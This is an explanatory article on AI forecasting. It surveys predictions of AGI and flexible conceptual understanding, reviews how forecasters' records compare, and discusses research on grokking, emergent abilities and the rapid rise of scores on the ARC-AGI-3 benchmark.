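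Kurzweil's date looks much better than it did in 2002, but that does not make him a reliable forecaster in general. Armstrong had volunteers check the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they judged more than half to be plainly false. Kurzweil was also forecasting human-level intelligence, and he could win the bet without any machine having it.

### Chollet's one-year estimate

Short-range forecasts have produced clearer results. In February 2026, before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet expected AI to master it in "about one year", according to posts quoted in a Hacker News thread started by intenex. His forecast was conditional on the big laboratories targeting the test directly. Models did very badly with a minimal harness, but he expected such targeting to raise their scores fast.

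The games came out on 25 March, and the leading models scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto observed in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put AI at the top by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in early September. Chollet said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected, and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI.

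One reader in the Hacker News thread asked whether six months instead of twelve was a big difference, and for a single offhand estimate it isn't. The result also depends on the harness. With the standard one, the best score in early December was still only 81.2%, so a year may turn out to be about right by that measure.

The foundation also wrongly expected machines to keep needing more moves than people. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model, once it has worked out a game's rules, generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This error is more informative than a score arriving earlier than expected, because the forecast was about how machines learn.

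### Who has been most wrong lately?

Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd writes about AI and careers and is more bullish than most.

| Group | Todd's verdict |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) | Too slow, by the most |
| General public | Too slow, also among the worst |
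| AI experts | Better, but still too slow |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too optimistic |

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months, an error small enough to correct for.

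Todd's own numbers were also too low. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training, training with rewards, more computing time per answer, and better software for agents. So far they have, but he greatly underestimated the speed of progress. He expected models to reach only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, and they reached 94% by September.

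An older tournament partly supports this ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall, but the questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of this at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

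Some forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people predicted AI test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and the result 82%. These forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, and many of them knew that o3 had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. When progress is speeding up, forecasts that look further ahead underestimate it by more, which may explain why this survey did so much better than the 2022 tournament.

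Forecasts of what AI will fail to do can become outdated even sooner. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits a prediction about the limits of AI at video games that year. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished a related game, Pokémon FireRed, in about 50 hours of play, which the article describes as not far from a typical ten-year-old's time.

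Todd's evidence is not enough reason to make the next forecast earlier still. It covers one unusually fast period, and its surprises are not independent, because the same improvements in training raised scores on many tests at once. A forecaster who judged the field by the successes of the late 1950s would have expected progress too soon, as Simon did.

### Scores are easier to forecast than understanding

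The record is also lopsided, because it mostly covers things that someone could count. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that forecast rapid progress towards superintelligence. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found that AI had met the benchmark forecasts, but that revenue was behind schedule in June 2026. It did not count the predicted "shocking qualitative leap" as a success, since the change had not felt the way Aschenbrenner described, and nobody had said in advance how to measure such a leap.

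Greg Brockman's prediction about GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that in a couple of years people will look back and say AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Even if many people say so in 2028, they may only have adopted a looser definition of AGI.

Even a precise forecast can mislead people about machine understanding. Simon correctly predicted that a computer would become the best chess player, but he expected it thirty years too soon. The computer that won had none of the general intelligence that Hofstadter thought it would need, so people could infer almost nothing from the date of its win about when machines would use concepts as people do. ARC-AGI was meant to be harder than chess to master without understanding, and probably is, but even its makers don't treat a perfect score as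 proof of AGI.

Forecasts of understanding are better when they name several very different tasks in advance. Marcus tried this in 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI managed three of them, but he did not take the bet. The mathematical task looked remote then, but by late 2026 AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of famous problems. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen still looks like the hardest of the five.

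## When is it expected now?

Almost no forecaster gives a date for flexible conceptual understanding. Forecasters predict events that are easier to recognise, such as a machine doing every job more cheaply than a person. Their dates range from next year to the end of the century, partly because they are predicting different events.

| What has to happen | How close is this to flexible conceptual understanding? | Latest estimate |
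|---|---|---|
| "Minimal AGI": a machine can do the kinds of thinking people typically can | Very close | 65% before 2028 (Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind) |
| AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike its training | Close, but at a professional's level | 47% of 103 researchers say it exists or is at most two years away (October 2026) |
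| One system passes a list of tests, including a long Turing test and building a model car | Partial, and it also needs a robot's hands | November 2033 (users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026) |
| AI beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | Requires it and much more | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Requires it and much more | 2042 (AI researchers, asked in December 2024) |
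| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Requires it and much more | 2098 (same survey) |
| Full automation of work | Requires it and much more | 2040 (the researcher Ege Erdil) |
| An AI company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | May not require it | 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
| AI does eight of ten tasks named in a 2024 bet | Some of the tasks test it directly | 17% by the end of 2027 (Metaculus users, January 2025) |

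A machine that did every task better than people would need flexible concepts, so AI should have them by the time such a machine exists, and could have them decades earlier. An automated AI researcher might not need flexible concepts, so AI could develop them after one exists.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of answers comes from the research group AI Impacts, which since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. The latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026. The group asked some participants when AI would be able, unaided, to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance.

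| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for AI that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released and researchers moved the expected date 12 years earlier. They probably had no firm basis for the earlier estimate, since they changed it so much in little more than a year.

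In the latest survey, the date by which machines are expected to be able to do every occupation is 56 years later than the date for every task. It should not be later, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps "task" makes people think of a short piece of work on a screen, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a plumber.

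*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, combines the two questions into one estimate. It also presents evidence that the dates for tasks have been reported far more widely than the later dates for occupations. People who have seen only the 2042 figure, which is for tasks, have therefore missed the later forecast.

The sample has limits too. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruited from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate all the results of 2026.

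A more recent but much smaller poll, by the news site Cybernews, questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said AGI was here or at most five years off, at least 18% must have said this and also that a breakthrough was necessary.

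### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

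The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. But these figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered only 80% likely. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. (The result is rough, because each median may come from a different expert.)

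The question also concerned opinion, since panelists gave the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises a related question. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute presented those shares as probabilities. If everyone expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", that does not mean rapid progress has a 23% chance. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asked for a probability. But experts could argue for years after a machine met the definition, as they now argue over whether AGI is already here.

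The panel's short-range forecasts give some idea of how far to trust its long-range ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Experts again expected too little, as Todd found for the past 18 months, though this doesn't show how wrong their date of 2050 is.

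Metaculus users gave an earlier date. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (March 2026) put their estimate for "strong AGI" at about November 2033. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The date therefore depends partly on robotics, since a system that understood concepts as well as any adult would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car.

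The people in the 2025 prediction survey whose forecasts of test scores were about right expected even faster progress. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who choose to fill in such surveys tend to follow AI closely, which may make them better informed and more excited about it than most. Like the other panel estimates, this one predates the games and proofs of autumn 2026.

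### Individual forecasts in autumn 2026

The largest change that autumn came from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating programming and taking over its own development in 2027. By January 2026 Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than that, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a new date of "around 2030", with superintelligence in 2034. News articles still repeated the 2034 date in October, but Kokotajlo had brought his forecasts forward in April and again in August.

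In November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, who made the group's most aggressive forecast, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then. All of them now expect an automated AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

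Their other forecast is more relevant to concepts. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Such a system would almost certainly have flexible concepts, so their forecast implies roughly even odds that AI will have them within 13 months.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He gave a little under a 50% chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asked why METR's report had changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. The question is fair, but a report from an outside group with access to internal data is better evidence than a company's own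 word.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, also now expect AGI sooner than they did. In September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still listed Hassabis's earlier forecast of AGI in five to ten years as open. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years. By AGI he means a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg's estimate of a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, which Digg reported on 25 November, sounds bolder but sets a lower bar. A minimal AGI only has to do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, not match Einstein. Of the current forecasts by well-known researchers, Legg's comes closest to giving a date for flexible conceptual understanding.

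On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel hosted, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. François Chollet also brought his date for AGI forward after GPT-6 Astra.

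Others still expect a long wait. Yann LeCun thinks human-level AI is a decade away, according to AI Forecast Ledger. Voss quotes Gary Marcus as calling claims of imminent AGI "marketing" by people who don't know the original definitions or are lowering the bar on purpose. In their Nature commentary, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue instead that general intelligence has already arrived. Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone made the same predictions about what machines will do next year.

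### Where the dates come from

Many forecasters start by extending a trend. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from US job descriptions. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues, the leading models will succeed at most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. But success meant work of minimally sufficient quality, and the researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt. The trend is weak evidence about tasks outside the sample, and flexible use of concepts matters most in unfamiliar cases.

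Task length is another popular trend for forecasting. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizon to predict when an automated coder would arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo now estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months, down from 5.5 months. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

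An example shows how much these choices matter. If the horizon starts at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant, reaching one year of work takes a little over nine doublings and reaching three years takes almost eleven.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year of work | June 2029 | August 2030 |
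| Three years of work | January 2030 | May 2031 |

In April, Kokotajlo's date was mid-2028, earlier than any of these, which implies that the doublings will come faster and faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people disagree strongly about this, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Another problem with the method is that the length of a task may not reflect how flexibly it requires someone to use concepts. A ten-hour programming job may be routine throughout, while a joke that takes five seconds to read may depend on stretching an idea in a way nobody has before.

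Because of these weaknesses, they now prefer to measure "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate the growth of the excess. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. Doubling it to 1 makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again to 2 makes them three times as fast. The weak step is estimating the current uplift, since people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

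In November the group used several methods to estimate when an automated AI researcher would arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The group also could not confidently explain why its August model had been so wrong.

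Other forecasters start from computing power. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a network comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The weak step is deciding how much computation is enough, because plausible answers differ by many factors of ten.

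The same approach can produce pessimistic forecasts. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers predicted that AI progress would stall by 2027 because chips were improving more slowly. According to his figures, which Voss reports, one new generation of Nvidia chips tripled performance for 1.7 times the power. The next gave only 2.5 times the performance for another 1.7 times the power, and took twice the chip area. Performance per unit of power therefore rose by about 76% and then 47%. But better training methods can get more out of the same chips, and progress sped up in 2026.

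A third approach sets aside the details of AI and uses a reference class, a set of similar cases in the past. It considers only that people have tried to build human-like machines for 70 years, since the Dartmouth summer of 1956, and have not yet succeeded. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of success in the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, as *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). For the next ten years that is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. If we start counting in 2012, when large neural networks began to dominate AI, it is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. The rule does not specify which year to start from, and neither estimate takes the existence of GPT-6 Astra into account.

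All of these methods involve judgement, and some forecasts consist of little else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem the year after the survey. The experts disagreed widely even about a well-defined event, and understanding is much less well defined.

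### The Marcus and Brundage wager

One forecast tests comprehension fairly directly. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the stakes as $2,000 from Marcus against $20,000 from Brundage, with the winner choosing the charity. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

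The rules are meant to keep the test general. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. The suggested budget for each task is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges will have wide discretion and may take months to decide.

On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The judges have not ruled on any of them, so the last column is an estimate.

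| Task | Closest evidence by December 2026 | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists, and know when to laugh | Models can take in long videos, but answering some questions well is not the same as following a whole film | Perhaps |
| Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | Models can read a whole novel at once | Probably |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Models write fluently and can search for sources, but still make factual errors | Perhaps |
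| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's small games; Claude Fable took about 50 hours to finish Pokémon FireRed | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Models with access to legal databases can check that a case exists | Probably |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | OpenAI's agents complete under half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and finished-looking work can hide mistakes | Not yet shown |
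| Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction | No AI-written book has a comparable reputation | No |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No AI-written screenplay has a comparable reputation | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level discoveries | AI proved famous results in mathematics, but a person chose the direction of the Riemann proof and experts disagree about how new the ideas are | Arguable |
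| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | AI has produced computer-checked versions of very long proofs | Very probably |

The wording of the tasks leaves much to the judges. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the last task became a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and a model must succeed on all 20 to pass. The papers may rely only on results that are already in computer-checked libraries or that can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. None of the other tasks has such a clear pass mark. For example, it is unclear how many small mistakes about a character's motives would show that a model had not followed a film.

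The tasks about films and novels come closest to testing whether a system can use concepts flexibly. To see why a character's kindness was really revenge, a viewer has to recognise a familiar concept that the writer has deliberately disguised. The film must be new and reviews aren't allowed, which makes it harder to succeed by repeating what critics wrote. Knowing when to laugh is an even better test, since many jokes depend on a sudden change in what a word or situation means.

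The overall result will be less informative. To reach eight, Brundage needs AI to complete at least one of the two writing tasks or the scientific discovery task, which are all beyond nearly everyone. Marcus could therefore win even if AI followed every film and novel as well as an ordinary person, and it's also possible for Brundage to win with a system that misses the jokes.

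## Would the change be gradual or abrupt?

An abrupt change could mean any of three things. A concept might form suddenly inside a network during training. A new model might do something the previous model could not. Or the world might change so fast after some threshold that hardly anyone has time to adjust. Any of these can happen without the others. A network could acquire thousands of concepts, each suddenly, and still improve smoothly overall. A company could release a model far more capable than its last one, while offices and schools carry on much as before for years.

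### During a training run

In clock arithmetic, numbers wrap around, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on half of a table of results from this kind of arithmetic, using 97 numbers instead of 12, and tested them on the other half. In one run, the network had memorised its half after about 1,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to its connections. It did little better than guessing on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and got almost everything right only near a million. Power's group called this delayed leap from memorising to generalising "grokking". *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a theory of the delay but still describes its length as an unsolved puzzle.

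A more gradual process underlies the sudden jump in the score. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network added numbers. It turned each number into an angle and added by rotating, much as a clock hand does. This mechanism developed gradually while the network was still failing on sums it had not seen. The score rose sharply only later, as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

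Large language models learn under different conditions. They see most of their training text only once, and the text mixes every subject and style, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) points out. They may also start to generalise at very different times on different tasks, so the change need not happen across the whole model at once.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They identified the shortest phrase that carries the contrast in each pair, to account for what the model had already been exposed to. Generalisation came late in all five areas of grammar they studied. Afterwards, directions in the network that represented grammatical concepts predicted more accurately which sentence was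 acceptable. This resembles Li and Webb's finding that some small networks developed abstract roles long after their scores had levelled off.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence that a concept can arrive suddenly. The researchers trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and tested them on a small blue circle, which none of them had seen. To draw it, a generator has to treat size and colour as separate properties that it can combine. Early in training, the generators drew something close to one of the familiar classes. Later, their output turned sharply towards the right combination.

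In one experiment, some of the five runs reliably produced small blue circles after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The researchers then tried exaggerating the colour in the request, or adding the "blue" component directly to the network's internal representation of it. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, and neither worked before. So the networks could combine size and colour before ordinary requests could get them to do so. The gap was wider with photographs of faces. A network that had seen few clues to the combination never produced women in hats on request, even after two million steps, but did when the researchers intervened.

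Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, because they found a sudden change even in what the network could do internally. But they measured the share of images that came out right, and a finer measure might show the ability building up gradually. The concepts were also very simple. Size and colour can vary independently, whereas "bridge" or "revenge" depends on relations among many parts.

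The networks learned colour sooner when red and blue contrasted more strongly in the training images. When the team left the word "red" out of some descriptions of red triangles, the networks took longer to separate colour from shape. When the team left it out of all of them, the networks produced a red triangle when asked for a blue one. A model trained on ordinary text should therefore learn different concepts at different times, depending on how clearly the text separates them.

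A model's average performance can improve smoothly even if it learns each skill suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn skills in separate chunks, starting with those that are useful most often. If a model learns 10,000 such chunks, each one moves the average by a hundredth of a percent, too little to show up as a jump. But if a task depends on one particular chunk, performance on that task can improve suddenly when the model learns it.

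### Between one model and the next

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could do almost no three-digit addition, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Another example, closer to concepts, is a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for instance, has different meanings in "the bank of the river" and "a loan from the bank". Even the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance on this test, and the first model to beat chance was a version of Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters.

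Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how ability is measured. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a steady improvement. They also made image networks appear to improve abruptly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

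Suppose a task has 20 steps, one mistake spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column will think the model suddenly went from bad to good. With 100 steps the change comes later and is sharper, since 95% accuracy per step gives less than 1% success, 99% gives 37% and 99.9% gives 90%.

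This explains the shape of the curve, but a person who needs the whole task done still experiences a jump, so the measure is not an artefact if people care about what it measures. A set of accounts may be useless with one wrong figure in every 20 but fine with one in every thousand.

Some jumps also remain when researchers give partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on certain tests, even with partial credit, models stayed at chance until their text-prediction error fell below a particular level, and then improved. Schaeffer's group never claimed that real jumps were impossible. A change of method can also produce a jump without any change in model size, as reasoning training did in 2024, when o3 raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 5% to 75.7%.

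### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC-AGI-3 games launched in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Any explanation of this rise has to account for the scoring formula, which squares a model's efficiency compared with people, and the harness, which determines what the model remembers between moves.

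The effect of squaring is limited. A model that finishes a level with efficiency *e* (the human number of actions divided by its own) scores *e*² on that level. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. On a finished level, *e* is therefore at least 0.2, which means *e* is at most five times *e*². So a model's score without squaring could be at most five times its official score. It also can't exceed the square root of the official score, because the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The last column of the table gives the lower of these two limits, calculated from ARC Prize's published results.

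| 2026 | Model | Official score | Highest possible without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 2% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 28% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 55% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 79% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | 100% |

Squaring could account for much of the late acceleration, but not for the rise itself. If every model's unsquared score were at its limit, the scores would climb fairly steadily over the summer. Without squaring, GPT-5.5 would still have scored no more than about 2%, because it left most levels unfinished, and an unfinished level earns nothing under either formula. Opus 5 would have scored at least 26%, even if it had earned the maximum speed bonus on every level it completed.

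The scoring formula matters most when a model finishes levels slowly. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 25 public games with two harnesses. With the first, the model completed 70 levels but took on average 15 times as many actions as people, and its official score was 8.3%. With the second, it completed only 64 levels but took on average about one and a half times as many actions as people, and its official score was 20.5%.

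The harness explains more than the formula does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and summarised its history. Opus 5's official 30.2%, on private games, had looked like a fourfold leap over GPT-5.6 Sol in 15 days. Some of that leap may have come from how the foundation connected to the two companies' models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the connection the foundation used for OpenAI's model lacked memory features that Anthropic's already offered.

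Older models improved even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.5% in Karten's harness, against an official 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 officially scored 0.5%, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists a self-reported 36.1% for it with a harness from the company Symbolica. The paper also lists a self-reported 95.5% for Opus 5 with an open harness called Prime Agent. If these results are sound, models from before the launch could already do much of what the games require, and the official curve started too low. Park's image networks are a small-scale parallel, since they had an ability that ordinary requests didn't bring out.

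These figures may be misleading. Anyone can study the public games while building a harness, so some of the understanding may be the builder's. It is also unclear whether the public games are easier than the private ones. The technical report describes them as materially easier, but the foundation's later testing policy describes them as harder than the private games it uses for company models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, which fits the technical report's description better.

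A harness also needs a model that can use it. Banwait adapted Prime Agent, the harness behind Opus 5's 95.5%, for an open model that had to run on a single graphics chip, and it scored only 0.27% on the hidden games of a contest. The model restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without winning one. Banwait attributes the failure to perception. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the opening level of a game as a table of numbers and failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture of the same level it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write code it needed six, compared with about ten for people. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the difference between failing and finishing in fewer actions than people is large. After Banwait added software that describes the objects on the screen, the system scored 16.53% in the contest.

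The technical report disputes that perception is the obstacle, because models have solved games from the same tables of numbers once someone gave them a hand-made strategy. But a model can also learn from such a strategy what to look for. Both points suggest that a model may have the concepts needed for a game and still fail to recognise where they apply.

Training aimed at the test is another possible cause. Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two rivals, and improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one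 that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that a bad result on one odd game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also done better than Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the improvement was broad, though much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

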